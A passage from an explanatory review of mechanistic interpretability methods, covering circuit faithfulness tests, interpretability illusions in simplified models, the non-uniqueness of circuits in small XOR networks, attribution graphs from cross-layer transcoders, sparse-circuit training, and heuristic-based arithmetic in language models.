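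The equivalence test is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model and ignores by how much. The circuit in the four-prompt example scores higher on two prompts and lower on two, so a circuit with this pattern over a whole dataset would pass. A circuit that always scored slightly lower than the model would fail, even if it stayed within 1 percent. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, since it only means the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one. Reporting the distribution of errors over individual prompts would be more informative. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

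### Simplified networks on new kinds of input

Even small errors on every tested prompt would not guarantee small errors on other kinds of prompt. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, and an attention head in its second layer does this. The head attends most to the earlier positions whose key vectors best match the current position's query vector.

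A common way to interpret such a head is to keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions necessary for new patterns.

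A description can match a network on the test inputs and fail elsewhere if it omits a term that hardly varies on those inputs. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and the variance of x₂ on the test inputs is only 1 percent of that of x₁. The description "the output is x₁" then leaves about 1 percent of the output's variance unexplained on the test inputs, but 50 percent on new inputs where x₁ and x₂ vary equally.

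Simplifying a network can also make it seem to generalize better than it does. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention pattern with one that puts all the attention on the best-matching bracket. This version was faithful to the original on new patterns, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those deeper sequences, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version slightly more often.

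A similar gap appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original on these words to 75 percent for Java and to as little as 61 percent for the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other cues in real code also indicate which bracket comes next. Whether a description carries over to new inputs depends on the kind of change, so researchers have to test each kind separately.

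### Many circuits for one small network

Other descriptions might also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

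In this network, each of 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on its own. Méloux and colleagues then listed every consistent way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. Interventions are the usual way to distinguish between mechanisms that give the same output, but here they did not single one out.

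Increasing the width made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. If increasing width singled out one explanation, both numbers would be expected to fall.

Some of this growth comes from counting subsets of neurons. If ten neurons have the same role and any five are enough, there are 252 ways to choose five, but they all describe one mechanism. In a mean-field description they would count once, because it specifies only the distribution of neurons. If the self-consistency equation has a single solution, the wide limit could therefore have only one distribution, except where a few specialized neurons perform the computation. Networks with at most five neurons per layer are too small to test this on.

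Even a unique distribution would leave the choice of algorithm open. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations of 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. A million identical neurons would have the same two readings. To choose between them, we have to look at whether later layers treat 1 and 2 differently, and those layers may use both readings.

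Training a network to do more tasks may reduce the number of explanations more than making it wider does. When Méloux and colleagues trained fixed-size networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of agreement at a coarser level, from studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even though the components that carried it out changed.

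Méloux and colleagues also ask whether explanations need to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. This is a good defence of competing explanations that agree on all inputs, but a weaker one when they agree only on the tested inputs, since they may make different predictions about the others.

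### Attribution graphs

The circuits described so far explain a task across many prompts. An attribution graph instead explains one output on one prompt, in terms of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to an 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe later replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

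The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose features read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement model for the 18-layer network had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, on which it was at least 80 percent confident. The two models often behave differently, partly because reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer.

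Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and fix the attention patterns and normalization (a rescaling step) at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

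These steps make the interactions between features linear on that prompt. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a later feature adds 0.6 to the later feature's input, and the whole input is the sum of such contributions. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent.

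In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a separate path to the output "DAG", through features that promote the word's first letter.

The added reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes. They influence later features but have no incoming arrows, so tracing backwards stops there. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders work best on ordinary text, and this prompt was unlike it. The explanation therefore failed on the kind of input that someone checking the model's behaviour might most want explained.

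Holding attention fixed leaves out another part of the mechanism. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed attention there. That match is the main step of an induction circuit. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct answer but not how it identified that answer.

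To test the graph's internal steps, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. The researchers also made the same changes in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged substantially over further layers.

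This comparison helps test whether larger dictionaries bring the description closer to the full computation. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the direction of a change's effects and worse at reproducing their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the error in size.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps that the original model takes. When features of the same kind activate one another through several layers, a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with a single feature in an early layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But on a prompt about capital cities, single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph omitted this interaction. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph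 misrepresents its mechanism.

### Training a network to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Here "sparse" refers to the connections between neurons, not to how rarely features are active.

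For each of a set of simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers reduced the model to the smallest circuit that could still perform it. One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit uses two MLP neurons in the first layer and one attention head in a later layer. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit works when the rest of the model is removed, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail at the task.

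This is much closer to the ideal of a small, necessary and sufficient circuit than the circuits in GPT-2 small. But at a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting text. Increasing the total size improves this trade-off, so a larger and sparser model can be both more capable and easier to interpret. Size may therefore help interpretability when the extra weights are used to spread out the computation.

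The trend was found on simple tasks in models far smaller than the leading ones. OpenAI could only partially explain more complicated behaviours, such as keeping track of a variable's type, and much of the computation in these models remains unexplained. Sparse models are also inefficient to train and run, so OpenAI hopes either to make training more efficient or to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models. Extraction would raise the question of faithfulness again, because a clean circuit in a sparse model does not show that an ordinary model uses the same one.

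### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Some behaviours may have no single compact circuit. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each favour some answers. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kind of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and favour answers in the right range. Others act as a lookup table and favour answers ending in 5 when the last digits are 6 and 9. The two kinds can determine the answer only in combination. If the rough estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Because the rules feed into one another, Ameisen and colleagues prefer to call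 them a "graph of heuristics".

One reply is that an account made of many small circuits can still be simple if each circuit is simple. For example, the rule "look up the last digit of the sum" covers all 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so nobody has to list them. Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and describe addition in language models with a version of the clock algorithm. They found subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the model kept much of its accuracy when they retained only those subspaces. Ameisen and colleagues regard their rough and precise features as essentially the same method, but some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description based on waves.

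The reply works well for addition because a short arithmetic rule organizes the table. A long list of heuristics for refusing requests might have no such rule, so researchers would have to label every feature correctly. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they looked only at examples of text. They mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5, which would also have to respond to numbers that end in 7 and 8.

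A bag of heuristics is also harder to extend beyond the tested inputs than an algorithm. For a sum near 95, an estimate accurate to about 10 percent leaves around ten candidates, and knowing the last digit narrows them to one. For a sum near 10,000, the same relative accuracy leaves about 1,000 candidates, of which 100 have the right last digit. So even if heuristics fully explained how the model adds two-digit numbers, we couldn't infer from them how it adds larger numbers, or whether it can.
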